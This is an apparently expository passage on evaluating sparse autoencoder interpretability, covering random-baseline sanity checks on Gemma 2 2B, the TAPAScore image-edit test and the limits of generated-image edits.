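In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with one part restricted. They froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values in one version and the encoder's in another. In a third, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for the quality of automatic descriptions (ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90), 0.69 for detecting concepts with a few latents (ordinary 0.72), and 0.73 for targeted edits (ordinary 0.72).

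The third version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to that start, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Still, a gap of 0.03 is too small for a high score to be evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own concepts. Accurate reconstruction isn't good evidence either. In artificial data with 3,200 known features that occurred at very uneven frequencies, the autoencoders explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features.

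### Changing one attribute at a time

A latent that beats an untrained baseline may still detect something that often appears with the concept, rather than the concept itself. To test this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. For the birds, the generator received a photo to edit and a second photo showing the new attribute, such as a spotted breast in place of a plain one. The edit had to keep the bird's identity, pose and background. For the scenes, the generator removed every instance of one kind of object. The final sets have 2,933 pairs of birds, covering 43 attributes, and 2,534 pairs of scenes.

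For each pair, the researchers record whether the latents matched to the changed attribute fire before and after the edit. A set of latents fires if any of its members does. A change from silent to firing counts as +1, the reverse as −1, and no change as 0. With Δ_add as the average for attributes that the edit adds and Δ_rem for those it removes, the edit score is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

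Suppose in 100 pairs the latents for the added attribute switch on 70 times and off 5 times, while those for the removed attribute switch off 50 times and on 10 times. The score is 0.65 − (−0.40) = 1.05. The maximum score is 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, because nothing is added to the scenes.

For the detectors in the first table, removing the sink from a picture that also has a mirror switches off the sink detector but not the mirror detector, even though "sink" and "mirror" are strongly correlated. The detector for sinks or mirrors also stays on, but the detector for a sink *and* a mirror switches off, just as the sink detector does. Telling those last two apart also requires removing a sink from a picture without a mirror, where only the sink detector is on before the edit.

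### Where matching and editing disagree

For two of the four types of autoencoder trained on the birds with CLIP, the edit score closely followed the matching score as the dictionary grew. For TopK autoencoders, which keep only the 32 largest activations for each image, the matching score rose until the dictionary had 2,048 latents, but the edit score peaked early and then fell sharply. Someone who used only the matching score would have chosen a dictionary whose latents respond poorly when the attribute itself changes.

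For the scenes, matching scores rose with dictionary size for every autoencoder type, then leveled off at roughly 512 to 1,024 latents. Beyond that size, edit scores fell for three of the four types, though for JumpReLU only at 4,096. The Matryoshka autoencoders' edit scores kept rising up to 2,048 latents but were lower overall. Across all types and sizes, the matching and edit scores were positively correlated for the birds. For the scenes, the correlation was near zero for the greedy sets and negative for single latents.

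One latent from a TopK autoencoder with 2,048 latents illustrates a possible reason. It was the best match for "sports ball", and its four most active images were all about tennis. Two clearly showed a ball, but one had neither a visible ball nor the "sports ball" label. A latent for tennis scenes would match "sports ball" fairly well but would still fire if the ball were removed.

A low edit score does not always mean that a latent is detecting a companion concept. A latent that didn't fire on the original picture can't switch off when the object is removed, so low recall also lowers the score. Larger dictionaries tend to have narrower latents, and three such latents may cover too little of a concept. Narrow latents may also respond less reliably to generated pictures than to the photos used for matching.

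Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, which fits their CLIP results better than their DINOv2 results. With DINOv2, the edit scores mostly fell less at large sizes, and the Matryoshka autoencoders did best on birds with the largest dictionaries.

### What image edits can get wrong

If an edit doesn't remove the object completely, a good detector correctly keeps firing, but its score drops. Klotz and colleagues first checked the edits with a classifier. People then reviewed the 2,504 scene pairs it accepted and rejected 36 percent, mostly because part of the object was still there. The final set contains only scene pairs that a person approved.

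People checked the bird pairs less thoroughly, reviewing only those that the classifier had flagged, about 54 percent of the total. They removed 130, or roughly 8 percent of the flagged pairs. In a later blind check, reviewers rejected 21 percent of flagged pairs and 11 percent of the others. The researchers estimated the remaining error rate at about 10 percent. It may be somewhat higher, because reviewers seem to have judged flagged pairs more leniently in the first review than in the blind check.

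An edit can also change more than it should. If the generator removes the mirror along with the sink, a mirror detector passes the test for "sink". To check for this, the researchers counted how often latents matched to unchanged attributes switched on or off. This happened in 12 percent of cases for the scenes and 21 percent for the birds. They consider these rates low, though the rate for the birds is about one in five. Some of these switches may come from latents that belong to several attributes rather than from faulty edits.

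Editing a picture may also affect how often latents fire, whatever they detect. If it made every latent 10 percentage points less likely to fire, all the edit scores for scenes would rise by 0.1. For birds, the effect would cancel out because the score subtracts removals from additions. The near-zero scores of untrained autoencoders suggest that any such effect is small.

Generated images are also less useful when the network works with unusual data. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* includes a network trained on satellite images, and the images generated for it had the wrong perspective and texture. On average, 75 percent of them activated the intended neuron, compared with 84 percent for a network trained on ordinary scenes.

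The edits cover only what the generator can change convincingly. In each scene, Klotz and colleagues edited the kind of object with the fewest instances or, in a tie, the one that filled the largest area. They did not add objects, because the results would often have looked unrealistic. Small objects in cluttered scenes therefore got less testing, although a detector may well rely on their surroundings to find them. Reviewers rejected every attempt to remove a computer mouse, which usually sits beside a keyboard.
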